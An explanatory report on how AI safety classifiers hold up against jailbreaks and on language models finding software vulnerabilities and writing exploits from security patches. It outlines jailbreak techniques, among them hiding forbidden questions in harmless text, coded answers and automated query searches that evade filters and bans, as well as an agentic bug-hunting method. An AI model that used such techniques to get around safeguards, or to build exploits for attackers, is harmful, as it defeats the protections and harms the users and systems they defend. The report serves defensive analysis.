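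In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a fully universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

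The 3,700 hours are the combined effort of all participants, about 11 hours each, so the winner needed far less. The figure is also a poor estimate of the average effort per universal jailbreak, because it rests on one success. If successes occurred at random at a steady rate, the true average could be as low as about 700 hours.

Some conditions favored the attackers. They learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real poisoner would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week and did not investigate people who kept setting them off. But the participants had only a week, and Anthropic did not announce the prizes until the third day.

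### Later versions

Further testing revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through harmless material, or have the model answer in a code that made sense only to someone who had read the question. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the question. This increased the computation needed for the safeguards by half, so the team looked for ways to reduce it.

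The final system screens every conversation with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing, so the probe takes almost no extra compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to determine whether to block. The system blocks only 0.05% of traffic, clearing roughly 100 flagged conversations for each one it stops, so the probe can be oversensitive without annoying many users.

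Paid testers attacked four versions. In the table, a flaw is high-risk if a single attack got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative computing cost | Test queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
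| One classifier for both | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a full one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a full classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Testers found four jailbreaks that got the first system to answer all eight questions, and each took an average of 27 hours to find. They found one for the second system, which took 100 hours. They found none for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, though they did find one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours.

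The savings in computing are clearer than the gain in robustness. At the first system's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 queries, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result also depends on who tests the system. The paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the third system either, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

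Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers add about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, and that the refusal rate on harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop came before the new design, since the paper's table shows that a retrained version of the old system already refused only 0.073%.

### Expert time, from minutes to hours

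The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts attack the leading companies' models and records how long they take. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a publicly known attack that worked on requests for help with biological weapons. On the second, an expert had to invent a new universal jailbreak, which took more than seven hours, or about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

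This compares only two systems, which AISI doesn't name, so it isn't an estimate of average progress. Davies, the head of AISI's red team, calls time "a pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Attackers also improve with practice, so an hour of their work in 2025 probably achieved more than an hour in 2024. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

Attack times vary about as much between types of request as they did between the two systems. Davies's team needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours across different providers' latest models. Open-weight models can be broken quickly because anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals and switch off the classifiers.

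AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work companies put into their safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attacks. AISI also suggests that topics with few legitimate uses are easier to guard, since a filter can be strict without blocking much useful work.

### Results from 2026

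AISI's 2026 results are less encouraging for cybersecurity, which has many legitimate uses. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, also reports six hours for what was then the newest ChatGPT.

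Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security site Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. OpenAI fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Timm and colleagues' random search later failed to break GPT-5.6 Sol. The two results are compatible, because AISI's experts could invent new techniques and OpenAI had fixed the attacks it knew about by the time of the random search. Other providers' cyber safeguards can be far weaker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the price of a universal cyber jailbreak on Grok 4.5 at $24.

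OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's next model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside testers also spent more than 1,000 hours on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*. Soon after launch, a well-known jailbreaker posted screenshots of answers on sensitive topics. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that they did not show a jailbreak, which in its view has to bypass the core safeguards and provide meaningful help.

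Fable 5's classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless but look too much like dangerous ones. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin" and set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Bansal reports that under 5% of requests go to a weaker model instead. That could be many times the 0.05% that the earlier weapons classifier refused, although the two figures cover different topics and may count different things. Anthropic later narrowed the margin for biology, so the classifier blocks far fewer harmless requests on that topic.

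### An automated attack and its real cost

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated attack had produced a universal jailbreak against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The attack took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330. People would need more than 8,000 hours to make that many queries at the pace of the 2025 public test, which was about 80 chats an hour.

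The $330 doesn't include the work of developing the attack, which took AISI months. A researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifiers as they stood in late November 2025. Anthropic began its trial of the probe-based system on real traffic in December, so the attack was probably tested against an older version. The attack also defeated OpenAI's GPT-5 filter. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added measures against it.

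The team also used accounts that were exempt from bans. Its queries set off many flags, which would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. AISI thinks better classifiers alone may not stop the attack, and recommends that companies also look for suspicious patterns across queries.

### What bans add to the cost

An invented example shows how much a ban could matter. Suppose an automated search needs 600,000 queries at a twentieth of a cent each, or $300 in total, and the filter flags half of them. The provider closes an account after a fixed number of flags, and the attacker then has to buy another. If n is the number of queries, q the price of each, f the share flagged, B the number of flags allowed per account and c the price of an account, the attack costs about

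nq + (nf/B)·c.

The table compares accounts that cost $5 with accounts that cost $100, perhaps because the provider checks a passport. All the numbers are invented.

| Flags before a ban | Accounts needed | Total cost at $5 an account | Total cost at $100 an account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bans | 1 | $305 | $400 |
| 1,000 | 300 | $1,800 | $30,300 |
| 100 | 3,000 | $15,300 | $300,300 |
| 10 | 30,000 | $150,300 | $3,000,300 |

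A strict limit on flags also gets innocent users banned. If the filter wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, someone who sends 100 a day will reach a limit of ten flags in about 200 days. The provider could avoid most of these bans by counting only flags from the same day. But a toxicologist who has 5% of their messages flagged would still reach the limit on about one day in 35. Providers may therefore prefer a milder penalty. For Astra, OpenAI makes the model refuse more kinds of request from accounts it considers high-risk, and checks more of those users' activity at once.

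An attacker can also avoid bans under a daily limit by going slowly. With 100 accounts, each stopping at nine flags a day, the search in the example would take 333 days and cost only $800. The limit would delay the search rather than make it expensive, but the provider could retrain the filter several times before the search ended, which might undo much of the attacker's progress. If the provider also compares queries across accounts, it might notice the pattern after 3,000 flags, on the fourth day, and close all 100 accounts.

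Bans do little against an attacker who already has a working jailbreak, since the search that set off the flags is over. One person can run the search and share the jailbreak, and everyone else can use it until the provider finds and blocks it. AISI's 10-minute success with a publicly known attack would have set off few flags, if any.

Penalties make it more expensive to search for an attack that gets past a filter, without making the filter more accurate. If an account costs $5 and is banned after 100 flagged queries, each flagged query costs the attacker about five cents more, or 100 times the price of the query itself. The whole search costs 51 times as much as it would without bans. To raise the cost as much through accuracy alone, the provider would need a filter that took about 51 times as many queries to break. Penalties work only if the attacker has to search on the provider's own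 service, where the provider can count failed attempts. Someone looking for a way past ModSecurity, or for a bug in OpenSSL, can install a copy and run as many tests on it as they like.

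## Language models searching code that was already heavily tested

Fuzzers used to do most of the automated searching for flaws in software that anyone can download. Language models now search by reading the code. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and initially gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers so they could fix their software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model found zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, in every major operating system and web browser.

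### How the agent searches

Their setup is simple:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container with no internet access.
2. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet gets a 5.
3. Many copies of the model work in parallel, each on a different file, starting with the highest-ranked. This keeps them from all finding the same bug.
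4. Each copy reads the code, guesses what might be wrong and runs the program to test the guess. If the guess fails, it may add debugging output, revise the guess and try again.
5. It reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that demonstrates it.
6. A final copy reviews each report and discards flaws that are real but trivial.

Running the program matters as much as reading the code. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that earlier models, such as GPT-4, only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be practical. An agent that has to produce a working test case can discard its wrong guesses. For memory errors, the sanitizers that fuzzers use provide a nearly perfect check. Sanitizers don't flag logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person, so fuzzers can't easily detect them.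 A model can look for these flaws by comparing what the code is meant to do with what it does.

The agent makes far fewer attempts than a fuzzer but chooses them better, because it can start from a suspicious line and work out what input would make that line fail. A coverage-guided fuzzer gets little information from each run beyond which code the input reached.

### Two bugs that fuzzing was unlikely to reach

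FFmpeg is a library that many video services use to decode files, and researchers have fuzzed it heavily. In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg keeps a table showing which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The table can hold numbers only up to 65,535, which FFmpeg uses to mean "no slice", but the counter that numbers the slices can go higher. If a frame has enough slices that one is numbered 65,535, the decoder treats empty positions as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

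The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame, so nobody ran into it. Coverage guidance doesn't help much, because a frame with 60,000 slices runs largely the same code as a frame with ten, so the fuzzer is unlikely to keep the larger frame and build on it. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Opus 4.6 Exposes Hundreds of Open-Source Vulnerabilities* relays a similar point from Anthropic, that even tests that run every line and branch might miss the bugs an earlier model found. Mozilla describes a Firefox bug of the same kind that fuzzers had missed for years, in which a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit number.

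The more intricate bug was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and often used in firewalls and routers. When two computers exchange data, the receiver can acknowledge separate ranges of bytes, and the sender keeps a list of the holes between them. OpenBSD's code checked the end of each acknowledged range but not the start. It would crash if one acknowledgment both removed the only hole in the list and added a new one. For that to happen, the start of the range would have to be at or below the hole and also above the highest byte acknowledged so far. These conditions would normally contradict each other, but the numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around, so a start far outside the real range can pass both comparisons.

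If the hole begins 1,000 bytes below the highest acknowledged byte, only about 1,000 of the 4.3 billion possible starts satisfy both conditions. A fuzzer picking starts at random would need about four million tries on average, and the connection would have to be in the right state each time. The bug had been there since 1998, and people had examined this part of the code. Check Point Research's *TCP SACK security issue in OpenBSD* describes a different flaw in the same list of holes, and OpenBSD fixed that flaw in 2019.

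Neither bug gives an attacker control of a machine. Carlini and colleagues think the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. OpenBSD (2026) wrote in its March patch notice that the other bug "could crash the kernel".

A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, is much worse because it lets anyone on the internet take full control of a server that runs the file-sharing service NFS. Mythos Preview found it and wrote a working exploit within several hours, with no human help after the first request. The flaw is an ordinary mistake in which the system copies incoming data into a space too small for it. Carlini and colleagues think such bugs survive because everyone assumes that somebody has already checked the file. Part of an agent's advantage is simply that it can check every important file.

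### What the searches cost

The OpenBSD search took 1,000 runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Finding the bug meant paying for the failed runs too. If only one run found it, the average cost of finding it again could be anywhere from about $4,000 to far above $20,000.

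The same search also produced several dozen other findings, which cost roughly $500 each if there were about 40. None was more serious than the crash, so the $20,000 search did not find a way to take over an OpenBSD machine. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. These amounts seem to cover only the runs, not the people who checked the results.

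Less carefully tested software can take much less effort to search. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (2026), Otto, a reporter with no coding experience, describes using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours. More than 40,000 sites used the plugin. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that a system built by the company Chainguard validated over a dozen flaws in one open-source project during a six-hour run with Mythos, and that most of them let an attacker run code without logging in.

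### Firefox, from 22 flaws to 271

Firefox is a good test because Mozilla has fuzzed and reviewed it for decades and publishes what it fixes. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search with Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 reported its first memory flaw after 20 minutes. By the time the researchers had checked and submitted that flaw, the model had found 50 more inputs that caused crashes. The researchers scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports in total.

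Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* confirms that 22 of the 112 bugs the model found were security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity. The other 90 were less serious. Some of those were of a type that fuzzers usually find, but the model also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

Mozilla then used an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found, 12 times as many as Opus 4.6 found. Mozilla had also built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, with many agents running in parallel, and it credits better techniques as well as better models. Its posts don't give the number of runs or the cost, so we can't tell from them how much of the increase came from the model.

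A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, questioned the count because the release notes credited Claude with only three flaws. Mozilla explained that it groups bugs found internally under a few shared catalog numbers. Firefox 150 had three such groups, covering 316 bugs across all discovery methods. The three flaws credited to Claude came from separate, earlier reports.

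Of the 271 bugs, Mozilla rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the bug. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and generally doesn't try to write an exploit. One such bug usually isn't enough to compromise the browser, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outsiders reported 41 of them, and about 37 came from older internal methods such as fuzzing. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

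Mozilla has seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it argues that Firefox's defects are finite and defenders can now find them all. Schneier agrees that the technology favors defenders, provided they can patch and get the patches to users quickly. But a search goes out of date as models and search systems improve. A defender who had stopped after the Opus 4.6 scan would probably have left most of the 271 bugs for anyone with a better model or search system to find. In May, Mozilla said it had not yet found all the bugs.

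### From crashes to working exploits

The models differ more in writing exploits than in finding bugs. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the Firefox vulnerabilities it had found and asked it to use them to read and write a file on the target machine. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and got partial control in 29 more cases. The test environment lacked Firefox's sandbox and some other protections, so an attacker would have needed further vulnerabilities to take over a real browser with any of these exploits.

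A second test used about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. The researchers ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. They graded the worst crash the model could cause on a scale from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control over what the program does next).

| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
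| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as the older models. It also took full control of ten fully patched targets, which neither older model did. Ten successes in 7,000 entry points, or about one in 700, is a low rate for any one target, but an attacker willing to break into any program can try them all.

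### A smaller harvest from curl

The results were much less dramatic on curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), written by curl's lead developer, describes a Mythos scan in May that covered about 178,000 lines of code and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behavior that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

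However, in the eight to ten months before the scan, AI tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl, probably including a dozen or more vulnerabilities. Stenberg notes that the first tools had easier bugs to find. The scan therefore shows that one more AI tool may find little after several similar ones have searched the same code, and it is weak evidence about how Mythos Preview compares with them.

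Curl also still had flaws. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* announces that the October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward. In November, OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, sent curl 45 more reports of suspected vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports that the team confirmed five, all low-severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backward, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. The team had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, which explains some of the rejections.

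### Other developers' systems

AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, disputes that Mythos Preview was a leap in capability. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models tested detected the FreeBSD flaw, including a small open model that costs $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model recovered the core of the OpenBSD bug. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that AISLE had told the models which code to examine and what sort of bug to look for, whereas the hard part of the original search was finding the vulnerable code.

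AISLE then tried the search without that help. *System Over Model* reports that AISLE's program, run with small models over a whole codebase, repeatedly detected the same FreeBSD flaw. By then the flaw was public and AISLE knew what a success would look like. The program also found new FreeBSD bugs, which the maintainers confirmed, and these are better evidence. Fort, in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, counts three FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in one release cycle, and five for AISLE and one for Anthropic in OpenSSL's April release. A competitor chose these comparisons, but they show that Anthropic isn't alone in finding new flaws in well-tested code.

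Earlier systems combined language models with fuzzers. In August 2025, the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched real open-source programs for flaws the organizers had planted. The systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

On CyberGym, a public test based on known vulnerabilities, the best models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Some of those vulnerabilities may have been in the models' training data, which is one reason researchers now prefer to count new ones.

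### Candidates, confirmed flaws and fixes

Counts of new flaws depend heavily on who has checked the flaws. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source scans with Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
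| Known to be patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but that figure includes bugs somebody had already reported and bugs the maintainers don't intend to fix. The reported total also includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside check.

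The models are better at telling real bugs from false ones than at rating their severity. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers found 90.6% to be real but only 62.4% to be high or critical. In an earlier sample of 198 reports, however, reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating 89% of the time.

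VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, is more skeptical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two. It also counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, far fewer than the 629 on the dashboard. Because so few of the published flaws were used in attacks, the findings suggest that these flaws have caused little damage so far. They don't show that the flaws were harmless, since maintainers usually heard about them before attackers could.

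The roughly 1,650 duplicates in the ledger, which VulnCheck treats as another failure, are a warning to defenders. A duplicate means that somebody else found the same bug independently, so an attacker with a similar model might find it too. Stenberg similarly thinks other people would probably have found the issues in the 45 curl reports if Anthropic had not.

Maintainers are falling behind on repairs. Only about 12% of the findings reported to them have a known patch. In May, a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that AI-assisted reports are now typically correct, though much too long. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), he describes curl's key maintainers as overloaded. Since October 26, the project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity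 flaws in public, where anyone can help fix them but attackers can also read the reports.

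## Security patches turned into working exploits

Publishing a security fix shows attackers where the flaw is, but the fix protects a machine only after someone installs it. The delay between publication and installation is called the patch gap, and a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere is called an N-day. Patching protects most machines only if the fix spreads faster than attackers can write exploits.

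### How a fix reveals a flaw

Suppose a program copies each visitor's name into a space with room for 64 characters, and its developers add a line that rejects longer names. Anyone who compares the two versions can guess from the new line that a name of 65 characters makes the old version write past the end of that space. The attacker doesn't have to search the whole program for the flaw, because the developers' fix reveals where it is.

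Researchers call comparing the patched and unpatched versions of a program patch diffing. With open-source software, attackers can read the change in the public code, often before the release that contains it. With closed software such as Windows, they have to compare compiled programs, which lack the variable names and structure that make source code readable.

Turning a patch into an exploit used to take scarce experts weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, cite the WannaCry worm, which struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft's patch. A public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw appeared in 2023, about two weeks after the patch. In a 2020 analysis by the incident-response firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. These dates record when somebody noticed an attack or an exploit, so some attackers may have had working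 code earlier.

### What Anthropic gave its models

Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much language models shorten this step. They chose 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript and 21 for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. They switched off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models for the test.

For Firefox, the model worked in a container with a command line, a text editor and no internet access. It received the code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the JavaScript engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the maintainers' test for the bug and withheld the advisory and the original bug report.

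In the Windows tests, the models had no source code. They received the old and new compiled programs, Microsoft's public debugging symbols and advisory, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, and a list of differences between the versions. They could test the programs they wrote on a live, vulnerable Windows machine, which the researchers had set to crash as soon as a memory error occurred.

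The first task was to trigger the flaw. A Firefox trigger counted only if it crashed the old version and not the patched one, which ruled out unrelated bugs. For Windows, the researchers recompiled each submission and checked that it crashed a fresh machine.

The second task was to write an exploit. On Firefox, the exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript can't normally reach and, as before, work only on the old version. On Windows, it had to go from an ordinary user account to SYSTEM, which has full control of the machine. A language model reran the Windows submissions and checked for cheating, such as replacing the command that displays the account name.

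### Eight exploits for each program

The models had three attempts at each flaw. The table gives the time for the fastest attempt at each, with work on all the flaws starting at the same time. The time for the last Windows exploit comes from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

| Result | Firefox, 18 patches | Windows kernel, 21 patches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaws Mythos Preview triggered | 14 | 18 |
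| Time to first trigger | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to last trigger | about 3 hours | under 6 hours |
| Exploits Mythos Preview wrote | 8 | 8 |
| Time to last exploit | about 12 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Flaws Opus 4.8 triggered | 11 | 15 |
| Exploits Opus 4.8 wrote | 2 | 0 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla had published the fix for the flaw it exploited 18 days before releasing the version that contained the fix, and the median gap for all 18 patches was 19 days. An attacker with the same model could therefore have had an exploit more than two weeks before ordinary users could install the fix.

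Mythos Preview was also fairly reliable. Given 50 attempts at each Firefox flaw, it triggered seven of the flaws on all 50 attempts. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one flaw.

Triggering the 18 Windows flaws cost about $2,200, and writing the eight exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost up to $20,000 without finding a way to take over a machine. The two systems differ in many ways, but much of the saving probably comes from starting with the few lines of code that the patches changed.

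Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and wrote a full exploit for one in the lowest category. Administrators who use these ratings to decide which patches can wait may be relying on estimates of how hard the flaws are for a human to exploit.

### What a real attack would still need

None of the 16 exploits is a complete attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine on its own, so a real attacker would have to lure someone to a hostile page and then break out of Firefox's sandbox. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. An attacker also has to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

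The researchers made the Firefox task easier by telling the model which changes were security fixes. Someone watching Mozilla's public code would have to pick those out from routine changes. A language model could presumably help with that too, but the researchers didn't test this.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without special expertise can now turn a month of patches into exploits in an afternoon. That goes somewhat beyond their results, because experts built the test setup and the model failed on more than half of the flaws. But an attacker may need only one exploit, and the model produced eight in a day.

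### Why fast patchers lose the most

Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organization's enrolled machines and forces a restart only on day 11. On that schedule, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of the machines received the update, according to Xiao and colleagues.

This changes the value of patching quickly, as a hypothetical example shows. One organization patches 90% of its machines in seven days, and another takes 43 days to patch half. Each patches a constant fraction of its remaining machines every day. The table shows the share still unpatched when an exploit appears.

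| Time to write the exploit | Fast organization | Slow organization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 hours | 92% | 99.6% |
| 7 days | 10% | 89% |
| 14 days | 1% | 80% |
| 30 days | 0.005% | 62% |

If the exploit takes 30 days to build, the fast organization has almost no vulnerable machines left by then. If it takes six hours, nearly all of the organization's machines are still vulnerable, and the average machine is exposed for 2.8 days. For the slow organization, cutting the time from 30 days to six hours raises the average exposure from 38 days to 62. The fast organization is still much safer, but patching quickly no longer makes its risk negligible.

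### What the field data measure

If attackers are already using language models this way, exploits should be appearing sooner after patches. Several companies publish figures on this delay, but they measure different intervals.

Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that the mean time to exploit in Mandiant's data fell to an estimated −7 days in 2025. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean includes zero-days, which attackers use before a patch exists, so it can be negative even when most exploits come after a patch. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after their patches and one flaw 180 days before its patch, the mean is −9 days.

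Exploits written from a patch can't predate it, so a mean below zero requires some zero-days. But faster exploits for N-days also lower the mean. In the example, if attackers exploited all nine patched flaws on the day of the patch, the mean would fall to −18. Mandiant's figure therefore doesn't show whether attackers are getting quicker at using patches, finding more zero-days or using zero-days for longer before anyone fixes them. The three flaws attackers exploited most often in Mandiant's 2025 investigations were all zero-days.

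VulnCheck measures the time from a flaw's entry in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities, to the first evidence that someone has exploited it. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) found such evidence for 884 flaws in 2025. For 29% of them, exploitation began on or before the day of the entry, up from 23.6% in 2024. The flaws in that 29% aren't all zero-days, since a vendor may announce a flaw before its CVE entry appears.

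The figures for early 2026 are mixed. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports that the share exploited by publication day fell to 23.4%, while the median time to exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. The median includes old flaws first seen exploited in the period, so it can fall simply because there are fewer of them. About 200 flaws had evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication, and Garrity gives comparable figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. The number of published flaws rose 45% in six months. Up to June, there was no clear sign of a surge in exploits written from patches.

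The security company Rapid7 counts the days until CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds a flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5 and the mean from 61 to 28.5. These times would also shrink if CISA listed flaws faster.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organizations took a median of 43 days to completely fix a flaw on CISA's list, up from 32, and completely fixed 26% of those flaws, down from 38%. Exploiting flaws became the most common way into an organization, at 31% of breaches, close to Mandiant's figure of 32% of intrusions.

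| Company | What it times | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mandiant | Patch to first exploitation, mean | −7 days | −1 day |
| VulnCheck | CVE entry to evidence of exploitation, median | 80 days | 120 days |
| Rapid7 | Time to a place on CISA's list, median | 5 days | 8.5 days |
| Verizon | Time to a complete fix, median | 43 days | 32 days |

Although patching slowed, organizations may have fixed about as many flaws as before. The median organization had 16 flaws from CISA's list to fix, up from 11, according to CISO Platform. Multiplying each number by the share fixed gives about four flaws in both years, though this estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share.

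None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, because none separates exploits that attackers wrote with a language model from those they wrote without one. Verizon's data also end in autumn 2025, so they predate the AI developments of 2026, as CPO Magazine points out. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and attributes most successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Public exploit code for new flaws grew 16.5% in 2025, and VulnCheck (2026) associates much of that growth with AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. The increase therefore doesn't show how much AI helped attackers either.

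### AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a rise in attacks, which it attributed to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct language models through an attack. Their designers originally built them to test a client's defenses.

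The most prominent framework was Artex, which its developer put online in July. The FBI's November alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes intrusions in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. Another campaign went through a backup service from the software company ConnectWise and led to attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 ConnectWise customer accounts.

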